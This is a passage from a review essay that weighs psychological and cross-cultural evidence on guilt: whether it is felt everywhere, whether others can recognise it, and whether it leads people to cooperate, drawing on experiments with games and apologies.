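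It would make sense for harming a friend to cause similar guilt almost everywhere, and for guilt over a missing ticket to depend on local custom. How guilty people feel about not paying for a television licence presumably depends on whether anybody they know pays for one. However, the norm-breaking scale was unreliable, with an alpha ranging from .21 in Portugal to .60 in Bulgaria. The Portuguese students' answers to its four items were barely correlated, so their average, the highest in the study, is also the least trustworthy. The empathic scale was not much better, with alphas of .47 to .60. Myyry and colleagues also studied only European students of psychology and the social sciences, 82% of them women, so similar scores in this group do not tell us much about the rest of the world.

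Even a reliable questionnaire would not make the averages directly comparable. Breugelmans uses a scheme by Van de Vijver and Leung that distinguishes three levels of comparability, and thermometers give a rough idea of it:

- **Structural equivalence:** the scales measure the same thing, though their units may differ, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- **Metric equivalence:** the units match but the zero points may not, as with Celsius and Kelvin.
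- **Full-score equivalence:** both match, so one can compare the readings directly.

The correlations in the table are evidence of structural equivalence. They suggest that students in the four countries mean much the same thing by guilt, but they don't show whether a rating of 4 in Jakarta reflects as much guilt as a 4 in Brussels. Breugelmans found that across all the characteristics taken together, Indonesians gave the highest ratings and Mexicans the lowest. An Indonesian average for guilt could therefore be high only because Indonesians gave high ratings in general. Giorgetta and her colleagues had a related problem. In one analysis, Italians rated guilt in the guilt stories higher than Americans did, but another analysis of the same ratings found no difference.

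There is no trustworthy ranking of cultures by how much guilt their members feel, but there are signs that guilt's importance varies. Dessi, Ren and Zhao (2023), in *Shame, Guilt, and Motivated Self-Confidence*, conclude from work in anthropology, economics and psychology that sensitivity to shame and guilt differs between cultures. They also found that people tend to be less self-confident where shame is more important relative to guilt. The same relationship held among immigrants to the United States, based on their cultures of origin, so it cannot simply reflect conditions in the countries where people live now.

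Guilt seems to vary with religion even within a single country. Dein reviews several surveys on this. In the Netherlands, Roman Catholics reported more guilt than Calvinists or people outside any church. In the American Midwest, Protestants and Catholics reported more guilt than Jews did. In another American study, Catholics and Lutherans scored higher than Buddhists and Episcopalians on excessive guilt towards others. Catholicism may encourage guilt, or people inclined to guilt may be more likely to stay in the church. Either way, Pereira and Lopes chose an unrepresentative example when they used Catholicism as their only religious tradition.

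A culture's reputation for guilt is even less reliable than a survey. Dein mainly examines the idea, common in novels, films and jokes, that Jews are especially prone to guilt, and he finds little evidence for it.

### When the language has no separate word

Not every language has its own word for guilt. While preparing a study of emotions and bodily sensations, Breugelmans could find no clear translation of "guilt" in the language of the Rarámuri, an Indian people of some 60,000 to 80,000, mostly small-scale farmers, in the mountains of northern Mexico. When the researchers described situations that would usually evoke guilt, their informants typically answered with the word for shame.

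Other languages divide these concepts differently. According to Dein, biblical Hebrew uses words from one root for being guilty, for compensation and for the offering that makes amends. Dein calls this the distinctive Hebrew term for guilt but also says the Hebrew Bible has no unique word for it, which illustrates how hard it is to decide whether a language has a word for guilt. *Guilt, Shame and Embarrassment* cites a count of more than 150 Chinese words for varieties of these three emotions, compared with a few dozen at most in English.

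Differences in vocabulary don't show that English speakers have fewer such feelings than Chinese speakers, or that the Rarámuri have no guilt. English speakers use "guilt" both for being at fault and for feeling bad about it, and they have no trouble telling the two apart.

There were also hints that the Rarámuri did feel guilt. A 1935 ethnography mentions a confession of theft, and later writers described the Rarámuri as very conscious of doing right and not harming others. In Breugelmans's preparatory interviews, people readily recognised the experience of feeling responsible for damage and trying to repair it, but they seemed to use the same word for it as for shame.

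Breugelmans and Poortinga (2006), in *Emotion without a word*, tested this with the Rarámuri and rural Javanese in Indonesia. The Javanese were a useful comparison because shame, or *isin*, is central to their traditional culture. Parents teach it to children from a very young age, and people regard someone with a sense of *isin* as virtuous. If guilt were largely a Western emotion, we might expect it to be missing from these two groups.

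The difficulty was to look for guilt without asking the Rarámuri about "guilt". The researchers did it in four steps:

1. They asked the Rarámuri for situations that cause shame, using the one word available, and asked the Javanese for situations that cause shame and for situations that cause guilt.
2. Dutch and Indonesian students, who do have both words, rated how much shame and how much guilt each situation would evoke.
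3. From these ratings, the researchers chose 18 situations that strongly evoked one emotion or the other.
4. They asked 229 Rarámuri and 213 Javanese to rate these situations on 29 characteristics of the kind Breugelmans had used with students, which cover people's thoughts, bodily sensations and wishes.

The Rarámuri distinguished the characteristics of guilt from those of shame in a similar way to people whose languages have a word for each. If they had only one emotion for both kinds of situation, they should have reacted to both in much the same way. For instance, wanting to repair the damage should have been about as typical of one as of the other, and so should wanting to hide.

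This is the best single piece of evidence that people can feel guilt without a word for it, because the answers did not depend on the word. The students' ratings determined which situations the Rarámuri saw, but could not determine how they would react.

The Rarámuri may have distinguished two kinds of situation rather than two feelings. A theft leaves something to return and a clumsy fall in front of the neighbours does not, so people might mention repair after one and hiding after the other even if they felt the same unpleasant emotion both times. The same could be true of the Belgian and Dutch students, however, and few people would conclude that Belgians have no guilt. Anyone who accepts this sort of evidence for the students should accept it for the Rarámuri too.

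### Is it the same emotion?

According to Dein, most anthropologists now think that culture constructs emotions, and some go much further. Catherine Lutz, for instance, held in 1988 that emotional experience is "not precultural but preeminently cultural". On this view, a feeling is defined by its role in a way of life. Catholic guilt, for example, comes with sin, confession and absolution. A constructionist may say that a wish to repair some damage, without any of these, is not enough to count as the same emotion.

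Universalists think people everywhere share the basic emotions. Breugelmans holds a moderate version of this view, which he calls psychological universalism. He expects guilt to have a common core of thoughts, feelings and wishes, but its expression, intensity and even some of its parts can vary between cultures. Such variation is therefore not evidence against his view. The view would be wrong if people somewhere connected responsibility, regret and repair in no particular pattern, or connected them with shame instead.

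The two sides disagree partly over what an emotion is. One defines guilt by its meaning within a culture, so differences in language and religion are differences in guilt. The other defines it as several components that tend to occur together, which researchers can compare even where the words differ. No survey can decide between these definitions, but there are reasons to prefer the second here. Critics of the constructionists have pointed out that researchers can say Rarámuri guilt differs from Dutch guilt only if the two have something in common to compare. The components are also what a programmer would try to copy, since a simulated agent could admit a fault and change its conduct without a doctrine of original sin.

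Constructionists have a stronger objection about translation. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has questioned whether researchers can describe even the components of emotions in universal terms. Breugelmans, for example, had to drop "tense muscles" from his study of bodily sensations because every Rarámuri translation strongly suggested physical illness. Words such as "responsible" could cause similar problems without anybody noticing. But accidental translation errors seem unlikely to produce nearly the same division between guilt and shame in several unrelated languages, and more likely to blur it.

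Breugelmans and Poortinga could also have missed parts of Rarámuri guilt that Western researchers never thought of, because the characteristics they asked about came largely from Western research. They reduced this problem by collecting their situations from the Rarámuri and the Javanese, but a list of 29 characteristics still leaves things out. Their method is better at detecting a shared core than at discovering what is special about guilt in one place, which ethnographers do well.

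Many studies of emotion also use university students, who tend to share habits and ideas whatever country they live in. A psychology student in Jakarta may have more in common with one in Louvain than with a Javanese rice farmer. Reviews that Breugelmans cites find larger cultural differences once researchers go beyond students and Western countries. Researchers debate whether student samples exaggerate the similarities or biased measurement exaggerates the differences in other groups.

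Breugelmans and Poortinga looked well beyond students, but only at two rural populations, neither of them completely isolated. The Rarámuri have long resisted Spanish and Mexican influence, so they have also had long contact with it. That contact could partly explain why their guilt resembles Dutch guilt, and a study of two populations cannot rule this out. Researchers would need similar tests in many small-scale societies, preferably ones with little shared history.

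The evidence makes it probable that people everywhere can feel guilt, in the sense of feeling responsible for harming someone and wanting to put it right, even where they have no separate word for the feeling. It does not establish Pereira and Lopes's claim that guilt is present in all cultures. Harming others is the most likely cause of guilt to be shared across cultures. Guilt over breaking rules probably varies with the rules, and a community may rely on guilt a great deal or hardly at all.

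## Can people recognise guilt in others?

Pereira and Lopes also claim that people everywhere can recognise guilt in others. Maya may feel terrible about the missed appointment, but this gives her friend a reason to trust her again only if the friend can tell. The simulated agents among which guilt persisted also had to recognise whether a partner was showing guilt.

Maya's friend might see guilt in Maya's face or posture, just as she would see fear there. Or she might infer it from what Maya did, what Maya says about it and how Maya behaves afterwards. If guilt has a fixed display, a stranger from anywhere in the world could recognise it, while inferring guilt may require some knowledge of how people where Maya lives make promises and apologise.

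### The search for a guilty face

Keltner and Buswell (1996) showed people photographs of a woman and a man posing fourteen expressions. According to *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions*, participants saw each photograph for five seconds and then had ten seconds to choose a label from a list. Since nobody knew what a guilty face looked like, the researchers tried three candidates:

- self-contempt (one corner of the lips tightened, head and eyes down), because guilty people may be angry with themselves;
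- sympathy (inner eyebrows raised, lips pressed together, head slightly forward), because they may feel for the person they harmed;
- pain (eyes shut, brows furrowed, nose wrinkled), because people often report pain along with guilt.

The table compares these three with the shame face, which has a lowered head and gaze. The researchers treated any rate below 7.2% as no better than chance.

| Expression | Most common label (woman, man) | Chose "guilt" (woman, man) |
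|---|---|---|
| **Self-contempt** | Shame: 45%, 35% | 22%, 9% |
| **Sympathy** | Sympathy: 33%, 43% | 10%, under 7.2% |
| **Pain** | Pain: 45%, 52% | Under 7.2% for both |
| **Shame** | Shame: 56%, 47% | 25%, 20% |

About half of the participants also identified embarrassment correctly (51% for the woman and 56% for the man), compared with almost nine in ten for disgust. Participants did not recognise any of the three candidate guilt faces well, and they chose "guilt" more often for the shame face than for any of the three.

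Perhaps the researchers posed the wrong faces, or guilt shows in movements that photographs don't capture. On the other hand, a list of labels makes recognition easier than it is in everyday life. Widen, Russell and colleagues (2011) found that 66% of people recognised a shame face when they had a list, but only 32% did when they had to think of a word themselves, even though the researchers accepted "guilty" as correct.

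Julle-Danière, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020), in *Are there non-verbal signals of guilt?*, made people feel guilty and observed how they reacted, instead of guessing in advance what a guilty face looks like. They asked 131 people living in Britain to write about a time when they had felt either guilty or proud, and to save the text on a USB stick. The experimenter then told the guilt group that they had corrupted the stick and lost all the other participants' data. A camera they believed was off filmed their reactions. On average, their self-rated guilt doubled from 1.35 to 2.7, though shame and distress also rose.

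People in the guilt group frowned in 19% of the video frames, against 8% expected from the control group, and were far more likely to touch their necks. The researchers then showed silent clips to 114 judges, saying each time that the person had just been told they had wiped important information. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges' guilt ratings averaged 36 for the guilt group and 19 for the control group. The ratings correlated at .47 with how guilty the people in the clips said they felt. Frowning and neck touching both raised the ratings.

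It is doubtful that the judges were seeing guilt in particular. The control clips lasted about seven seconds and showed people hearing that their file had saved correctly, while the guilt clips lasted 30 to 90 seconds and showed people hearing that they had ruined a study. Judges could have been distinguishing a bad conversation from a good one. They rated the guilt group as more surprised than guilty, and once the analysis controlled for group, self-reported guilt no longer helped predict the judges' ratings.

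Frowning and neck touching are not very convincing signs of guilt either. Nineteen people in the guilt group reported no increase in guilt, but they frowned in 29% of frames, compared with 17% for those who did feel guiltier. A frown may therefore just mean that someone is worried or confused. Neck touching is unconvincing because only 12.5% of people did it.

A second experiment by the same team casts further doubt on the frown as a sign of guilt. In *The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt* (2020), 109 pairs of friends or strangers had to move a device across a table without dropping a marble. The researchers then told one player in each pair that their poor performance had reduced the shared reward from £20 to £15. These players frowned more on hearing the news than before the game, but those who reported an increase in guilt frowned less than those who did not. The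 other players watched a video of their partner either hearing the news or listening to the rules earlier, and their judgements of the partner's guilt did not differ significantly between the two videos.

Looking guilty might not have helped the first player anyway. Partners who were close friends took more of the money for themselves if they thought the player looked guilty, but this effect disappeared when the researchers removed ten extreme values.

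Stewart, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *The nonverbal expression of guilt in healthy adults*, filmed adults in Ontario without an audience. Participants read remarks about themselves, such as "You waste much more food than average," and then watched short videos. The analysis covered the 77 people who reported guilt as their main feeling at least once. They tilted their heads down less when they felt guilty than during any other emotion studied, and they touched their necks too rarely for the researchers to analyse the gesture.

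Stewart and her colleagues suggest that people may look guilty only when somebody is there to see it, or that guilt has no clear display. The guilt may also have been too mild, since the videos meant to cause guilt produced it as the main emotion only 24% of the time. If people look guilty only when others are present, they may have some control over how guilty they look, which would also make guilt easier to fake. Singh and Bhushan seem right that nobody has yet found a reliably recognisable expression of guilt.

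### What makes an apology believable

Maya can say that she is sorry, so she does not have to rely on her face. Apologies work even though people can make them without feeling anything. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which betrayed players were more likely to resume cooperation if their partner apologised. *Sorry, Not Sorry* cites a meta-analysis of 175 studies in which an apology was one of the strongest predictors of forgiveness. It adds that an apology generally settles a conflict only if the injured person believes it.

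One reason to believe an apology is that the person made a sacrifice to give it. Such an apology is a costly signal, a display that is believable because faking it would take too great a sacrifice to be worthwhile. *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?* (Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea in Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. Participants imagined that a friend had wronged them and then apologised, either with or without a sacrifice, such as cancelling an important meeting to say sorry as soon as possible. In all seven countries, people thought the costly apology significantly more sincere, and the same was true among Buddhists, Christians and Muslims.

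The result held across an impressive range of places, but the participants were all undergraduates reading about an imaginary friend. They also judged sincerity, which is not quite the same as guilt. Someone who cancels a meeting to apologise clearly values the friendship, but could be acting out of fear of losing it rather than guilt.

The cost does not have to benefit the victim. In earlier experiments, Ohtsubo and Watanabe found that people who punished themselves seemed as sincere as people who offered compensation, such as buying the victim lunch. This makes the self-punishing agents in the simulations a little more realistic. But sincerity does not guarantee forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Higuchi state their finding in the title of their paper, *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, so Maya's friend may well believe that she is sorry and still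 not forgive her.

### What an apology means in Japan and the United States

Apologies may mean different things in different countries, even if giving something up to apologise makes the apology more believable in many of them. Maddux, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Differences in the Function and Meaning of Apologies*, surveyed 38 American and 40 Japanese female university students. The Japanese students remembered apologising an average of 11 times in the past week and the Americans 4.5 times, though individual numbers varied enormously. On a seven-point scale, the Japanese students were more willing to apologise for something a co-worker had done (4.2 against 3.4). The Americans were more inclined to think that apologising means admitting guilt, in the sense of being at fault (4.8 against 4.1).

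Maddux and his colleagues conclude that Americans use apologies to assign blame, while Japanese people use them to express general remorse. An American might therefore take a Japanese colleague's apology as a confession when the colleague is only sorry that something happened.

In a second study, 102 American and 103 Japanese students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. They watched a recorded interview in which the applicant apologised for filing an incorrect tax return in her last job and said it would not happen again. In one version she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in the other of filing the incorrect return on purpose.

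When the offence was deliberate, Japanese students were more willing than Americans to trust the applicant with something risky (3.46 against 2.83) and to give her responsibility. There was no significant difference when the offence came from incompetence. The paper's explanation is that the apology confirmed her guilt more strongly for Americans, which hurt her most when her honesty was in question. But every applicant apologised, so the study can't show how much the apology itself helped. Japanese students may have been more willing to employ her whatever she said. They rated her honesty only slightly higher than Americans did (3.39 against 3.20).

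Neighbouring countries can also differ in what counts as a proper apology. *Thoughts and Behaviors of Chinese and Japanese Doctors* cites work suggesting that people in Japan find compensation insincere without words of apology, while in China words without compensation may not count as an apology. Somebody who knows only one of these customs could easily mistake a person who feels guilty for an indifferent one.

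### Genuine and feigned remorse

Recognising remorse matters in court because a defendant who seems sorry may get a lighter sentence. In a University of Alabama thesis, *Exploring remorse behaviors*, 134 students recorded a story about a harm they had caused. Some were sorry and some were not. They then retold the story, exaggerating or faking their remorse.

Coders counted 25 kinds of behaviour. In the first recordings, students who were sorry were more likely to admit guilt, express empathy and promise not to do it again. When students were asked to exaggerate or fake remorse, they smiled less and made fewer excuses than before. They also expressed more empathy and made more promises, even though these were two of the best signs of real remorse. According to the thesis, the differences were so small that a judge would probably not notice them.

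Examining the face more closely might work better. UBC Okanagan describes a study led by Leanne ten Brinke in which 31 Canadian undergraduates talked about real wrongs with either genuine or fabricated remorse. Those who were faking showed a wider range of emotions and hesitated more. But the researchers found this by coding almost 300,000 frames of video, which nobody can do in a courtroom or in conversation. The study shows that fake remorse has detectable signs, but provides much less evidence about whether ordinary people can spot them.

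The Alabama thesis also surveyed 56 judges about how they assess remorse. They relied more on details of the case, such as the defendant's criminal record, an admission of guilt or an apology to the victim, than on crying or a bowed head. Many also checked whether the defendant's behaviour before the court date matched what the defendant now said. This seems sensible, since months of good conduct are harder to fake than a sad face. But the sign judges most often used to detect faking was the defendant looking away, which research has not found to be related to deception.

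### Display or inference

People probably recognise guilt mainly by inferring it from the situation and the person's conduct. Keltner and Buswell also asked people to describe events that had caused them guilt, shame or embarrassment. The guilt stories were about harming others or neglecting duties, the shame stories about falling short of important personal standards, and the embarrassment stories about breaking conventions in public. So someone who knows what happened has a good idea which emotion to expect, whereas people who see only the face often confuse guilt with shame.

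People can also make mistakes when they infer guilt. Maya's friend could assume that Maya feels guilty because most people would, when Maya has already forgotten about it. She might also fail to see guilt in someone like Darin Strauss, who felt guilty for decades over an accident that was not his fault. Seeing what people do afterwards helps observers avoid the first kind of mistake, which is presumably why an apology is more convincing when it involves some sacrifice.

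People in most societies can probably recognise guilt in this way among those they live with. Costly apologies seemed sincere to people in seven quite different countries, and the link between doing harm and wanting to repair it also appeared among the Rarámuri and the Javanese. It is much less certain that people can recognise guilt in strangers from another culture. In the USB experiment, whether participants were European or East Asian made no difference to how guilty the judges thought they looked, but the participants and judges all lived in Britain. A better test would ask people to judge members of a society whose customs they do not know, first from their faces and then from how they acted after doing wrong.

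## Does guilt make people treat others better?

Maya's guilt should matter to her friend only if it changes how Maya treats people. Pereira and Lopes assume it does when they say guilt supports cooperation. O'Connor's *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* cites research in which guilt-prone people were more altruistic and cooperative than others and broke fewer norms. But guilt-prone people may differ from others in many ways, and might be just as considerate if they never felt guilty. Researchers have therefore tried to make some people feel guilty and compared them with people who had no particular reason to.

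### Remembering a guilty moment

Ketelaar and Au published one of the first such experiments in 2003, which *Moral Emotions in Decision Making* (de Hooge, 2008) describes. Participants played 40 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma so that the researchers could see who tended to cooperate. Some then spent ten minutes writing about a recent event that had made them feel very guilty, while others described an ordinary day. Then everyone played another 40 rounds. Among people who had been uncooperative before, those who wrote about guilt now cooperated more than those who wrote about an ordinary day, but the topic made no difference among people who had cooperated from the start.

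Kjell and Thompson (2013), in *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour*, point out that the effect appeared only in the first ten of the last 40 rounds. The effect does not seem to come from feeling bad in general. When Nelissen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different game in 2007, guilt again made self-interested people more cooperative, while fear made cooperative people less so.

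De Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans then asked whether shame would work as well as guilt. They had 142 students at Tilburg University write about guilt, shame or an ordinary weekday. The guilt group described things like cheating on a partner or forgetting a friend's birthday, and the shame group described things like failing an exam or giving a bad presentation.

Each student then played a single round of a game with another participant. Both players had ten coins and decided how many to give to the other. A coin was worth €0.50 to its owner but €1 to the other player. If both kept all their coins, each got €5, and if both gave them all away, each got €10. A player who kept everything and received ten coins got €15. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, players were tempted to keep everything, but here they could also cooperate partially.

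The researchers also asked the students to choose between several ways of dividing points with a stranger, and used the answers to classify 126 students as self-interested or cooperative. The others answered too inconsistently to classify. The table shows the average number of coins students gave away.

| | Ordinary day | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interested students** | 3.41 | 6.04 | 3.04 |
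| **Cooperative students** | 5.24 | 4.93 | 5.53 |

Self-interested students gave away far more coins after writing about guilt, but not after writing about shame. Neither emotion had a significant effect on cooperative students. De Hooge argues that guilt adds nothing for cooperative people because they are already motivated to cooperate. This is not entirely convincing, because these students gave away only about half their coins and could have given more.

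Guilt and shame were also hard to produce separately. On a scale from 0 to 10, students in the guilt group rated the event they remembered 8.60 for guilt and 7.57 for shame. Those in the shame group reported a fair amount of guilt (5.38), yet the self-interested students among them gave no more than usual. De Hooge suggests that people may act only on the strongest emotion they feel at the time.

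A second experiment replaced the game with nine questions about how much students wanted to help other people at that moment. Self-interested students averaged 5.31 out of 10 after writing about an ordinary day, 5.41 after writing about shame and 6.36 after writing about guilt. Cooperative students averaged slightly lower after writing about guilt (6.06 against 6.72), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The increase among self-interested students was only just significant, and the thesis gives two figures for the number of students analysed (118 in the text and 129 in the table), so this experiment is fairly weak support for the first.

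Kjell and Thompson did not find the effect. They had 95 students at the University of East London write about guilt, joy or an ordinary day and then play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma for lottery tickets. The students believed they were playing a person on another campus, but their opponent was a program that cooperated at first and then copied the student's previous move. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they cooperated. The students' preferences for dividing points with a stranger did predict cooperation. There was some sign that the writing affected the first round, but the researchers advise caution about this result.

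The researchers suggest that their students were still learning the game and tried moves more or less at random, whereas Ketelaar and Au's participants had already had 40 rounds of practice. They also acknowledge that the earlier studies may have exaggerated the effect, since journals prefer to publish positive results. Their students may also not have felt very guilty. When the researchers tested the writing task on a separate group, it raised guilt on one questionnaire, but on a second one the guilt group did not score significantly higher than people who had described an ordinary day.

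Recalling something they feel guilty about probably makes some self-interested people more generous, but only for a short time and not in every game. Any effect is perhaps surprising, because the person who benefits is a stranger unconnected to the memory, and giving coins to a stranger does not make up for, say, forgetting a friend's birthday.

### Guilt towards the person harmed

De Hooge thinks guilt leads to this generosity to strangers because its purpose is to mend damaged relationships. In her account, guilty people try to repair the harm when the victim is present, but become more careful about their relationships in general if they can't reach the victim.

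They might also be punishing themselves, which students in Breugelmans's study said guilt would make them want to do. Giving away six coins cost a student €3, so the Tilburg game can't show whether students were being kind or punishing themselves. The second experiment is slight evidence for kindness, because its students said they wanted to help people, but saying so cost them nothing. A better test would let people who feel guilty give up money without benefiting anyone.

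Guilt over how one has treated a particular person is closer to everyday guilt. In Ketelaar and Au's second experiment, players who felt guilty about making an unfair offer in a bargaining game were more likely than others to make a generous offer in the next round, which took place a week later according to Kjell and Thompson. But the researchers did not decide who would feel guilty, so the players who did may have cared more about fairness all along.

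*Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it* reports similar results from a repeated game about sharing electricity at home. Anger led players to retaliate and defect more, while guilt led them to restore cooperation. Guilt may therefore matter most after a relationship has gone wrong, because a person who feels guilty about the first defection has a reason to start cooperating again.

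In *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied repair more directly, scanning the brains of about forty participants. Each participant and three other players estimated the number of dots on a screen. If any of the four got it wrong, another person supposedly received a painful electric shock. (The victim did not exist, and the other players were working for the researchers.) The participant then decided how much money to give the victim. The researchers varied the strength of the shock and the number of players who had made a mistake, which affected how responsible participants felt.

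After the game, participants rated how guilty and how ashamed they had felt about the different outcomes. They reported similar amounts of guilt and shame. Both feelings were associated with higher compensation, but the association was about twice as strong for guilt. People who scored higher on guilt-proneness also paid more, while shame-proneness had no significant relation to payment. However, participants rated their feelings only after they had paid, so some who gave a victim a lot of money may have inferred from the payment that they had felt guilty.

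Zhu and her colleagues also looked for a formula that would predict each payment. The best of the eight they tried was:

compensation = κ × (harm ÷ number of wrongdoers) + η

Here κ is how strongly a person responds to their share of the harm, and η is what they would pay in any case. For a shock at the highest level, 4, someone with a κ of 1 and an η of 2 would pay 6 tokens if they alone had made a mistake, but only 3 if all four players had. The formula predicted 31% of decisions exactly, compared with 9% by chance. This suggests people pay less when others share the blame, even though the victim's pain is the same.

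Shame may do more good than the Tilburg experiments suggest. De Hooge reports four further studies in which ashamed people behaved more generously, provided the decision was connected to what they were ashamed of. She thinks they wanted to restore a good image of themselves. So the contrast between helpful guilt and useless shame is clearest when people deal with a stranger who knows nothing about what happened.

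People can also make amends at someone else's expense. De Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues (2011), in *What Is Moral About Guilt?*, found in a series of experiments that guilty people treated their victim better by giving less to other people, while giving up nothing themselves. For example, Maya might normally divide £30 equally between herself, a friend and a neighbour. If she felt guilty about letting the friend down, she might give the friend £14 and the neighbour £6, and still keep £10 for herself. The friend could reasonably think that Maya was sorry, even though the extra £4 came from the neighbour's share.

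De Hooge thinks this happens because guilty people focus so much on the person they have hurt that they neglect everyone else. The coin game had no third person, so players could be generous only with their own coins. It may therefore make guilt look more selfless than it would be in a family or an office, where people can usually give away someone else's time or money. Part of Haidt's definition of a moral emotion is that it serves the interests of society as a whole. Guilt of this kind hardly meets that condition, because whatever the victim gains is taken from someone else.

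### Not wanting to let people down

The guilt in these experiments comes after a wrong, or at least after the memory of one. Economists are more interested in anticipatory guilt, because it can explain why people keep promises and cooperate in the first place. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, build on Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton's observation that people feel guilty when they fail to live up to others' expectations. In their theory, a player lets another player down if her choice leaves him with less than he expected before the game began. Economists call the wish to avoid this guilt aversion. In its simplest form, it makes a player's utility, or how good an outcome is for her overall:

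utility = her payoff − θ × (what he expected − what he got)

If he gets at least as much as he expected, the part in brackets counts as zero. θ (theta) measures how sensitive she is to guilt, and is 0 for Homo economicus.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Pereira and his co-authors use, he cooperates and trusts her to do the same, so he expects 1 point. If she defects, she gets 2 points and he gets −1, which is 2 less than he expected, so her utility is 2 − 2θ. If she cooperates, both get 1 point and nobody is let down, so her utility is 1. She prefers to cooperate when 1 is greater than 2 − 2θ, or when θ is greater than 0.5.

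The guilt here amounts to 2θ, and it has to be greater than 1 to stop her, just as the guilt cost γ did. Unlike γ, however, it depends on what the other player expects. Suppose he is going to cooperate anyway but is not sure that she will:

| Chance he gives her of cooperating | Points he expects | Shortfall if she defects | She cooperates if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
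| **50%** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **25%** | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **0%** | −1 | 0 | No value is high enough |

The less someone trusts a partner, the more sensitive to guilt the partner has to be before cooperating. This explains quite well why promises matter. Maya's friend counted on a lift to the hospital because Maya had promised one, and would not have been disappointed if Maya had never offered. The theory also explains why people sometimes lower expectations in advance ("I might be late").

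However, the theory implies that a guilt-averse person can treat somebody badly without feeling any guilt if the other person has learned to expect it. Most people would say that exploiting someone who expects it is still wrong, and many would feel guilty about it, perhaps even guiltier than if the person had not expected it. The theory therefore describes only one source of guilt.

For the same reason, guilt aversion cannot guarantee cooperation. If both players are sure that the other will defect, each expects 0 points and gets 0 points. Neither is let down, so neither has a reason to change, however high θ is. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove more generally that when players move at the same time and nothing depends on chance, any outcome that purely selfish players would have no reason to leave is also stable for guilt-averse players. They also prove that mutual cooperation becomes stable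 in games like this one if players are sensitive enough to guilt. So guilt aversion can sustain cooperation between two players, but they first have to expect it of each other.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg distinguish this kind of guilt from a dislike of blame. In one of their examples, Cleo has $2, which Ann and Bob can steal. A lone thief gets $2, while two thieves get $1 each. If Ann steals alone, Cleo ends up with $2 less than she expected, so stealing is worth 2 − 2θ to Ann, and she won't do it if θ is greater than 1. If Ann instead minds only what Cleo thinks of her, the threshold is higher. Cleo can't see who took the money, and if she suspects both equally, Ann gets only half the blame. Stealing is then worth 2 − θ, so θ has to be greater than 2 to stop her. If θ is 1.5, Ann will leave the money if she minds letting Cleo down, but take it if she minds only the blame.

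Experiments give the theory some support. *Moral emotions and partnership* (2013) studied a game in which one partner could take advantage of the other. Players treated their partner better if they believed that the partner expected more of them, if they had made a promise, or if they scored high on a measure of guilt-proneness. The result for expectations is hard to interpret because people often assume that others think as they do. A player who already plans to cooperate may suppose that her partner expects it, and her belief would then result from her plan rather than cause it. The evidence would be more convincing if players cooperated more after learning that their partner actually expected it.

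The formula is precise enough for a programmer to use as a training signal for an artificial agent. But it may not accurately describe what people feel, and one of the best-known findings about guilt and generosity does not fit it well.

### An experiment in 20 countries

Most studies of induced guilt used students in Western Europe or the United States. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) covered a much broader population, with 7,978 participants. *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025) lists national samples ranging from 371 people in Kenya to 466 in Egypt. The other samples came from Morocco, Nigeria, Asia, Australia, Europe, and North and South America.

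Participants played a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has to accept the result. They chose between an option that was better for themselves and one that was fairer to an anonymous stranger, and their choices had real financial consequences. The researchers compared three versions of the game:

- **Hidden information:** participants could find out for free how their choice would affect the stranger, but they did not have to.
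- **Full information in private:** participants learned the consequences for the stranger, and nobody else saw what they chose.
- **Full information in public:** participants learned the consequences and knew that their choice would appear online for the other participants to see.

According to the University of Amsterdam, 60% of participants choosing in private picked the fairer option when they had full information, but only 41% did when they could avoid that information. The share fell in all 20 countries, though by different amounts. Making the choice public had almost no effect.

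Participants also filled in a questionnaire about imagined offences, such as lying, damaging property or committing fraud, which measured how much guilt they felt relative to shame. More guilt-prone people responded more strongly to learning the consequences of their choice, but people in more guilt-prone countries did not. In *Guilt- and Shame-Driven Prosociality Across Societies*, a plan published before the study, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) had predicted that guilt would have a stronger effect in guilt-prone societies and shame a stronger effect in shame-prone ones. Neither prediction came true, which is further evidence against the old division into guilt cultures and shame cultures.

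The researchers committed to these predictions in advance, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most favorable result. With almost 8,000 participants, there is also little reason to doubt that people behave more considerately when they know how their choice will affect someone else.

It is less certain that guilt is the reason. The researchers varied what participants knew and inferred guilt from their behavior. But a kind person who never feels guilt would also need to know the effects of her choice to choose well. If Maya drops her usual coffee brand after learning that its growers earn almost nothing, she might be avoiding guilt, or she might simply care about the growers.

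In the 20-country study, information had more effect on people whom the questionnaire rated as guilt-prone, but this is only weak evidence that guilt was the cause. Questions about imagined offences may measure a readiness to act considerately rather than painful feelings, as TOSCA seemed to do in the Kent experiments. The 20-country study used a different questionnaire, but it could have the same problem.

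The 20-country study found that publicity had no effect, but it tested only anonymous publicity, so it doesn't show that shame does little. Participants' choices appeared under pseudonyms, according to Dolan (2025), *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity*, and few people would feel much shame about what strangers thought of a made-up name. Molho herself says that being seen by people who matter, such as colleagues or neighbours, might have a much stronger effect. Regner (2021), *What's Behind Image?*, provides some evidence for this from an experiment in which a third person learned how much participants had given. When participants were identifiable, those more prone to shame gave more.

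### Preferring not to know

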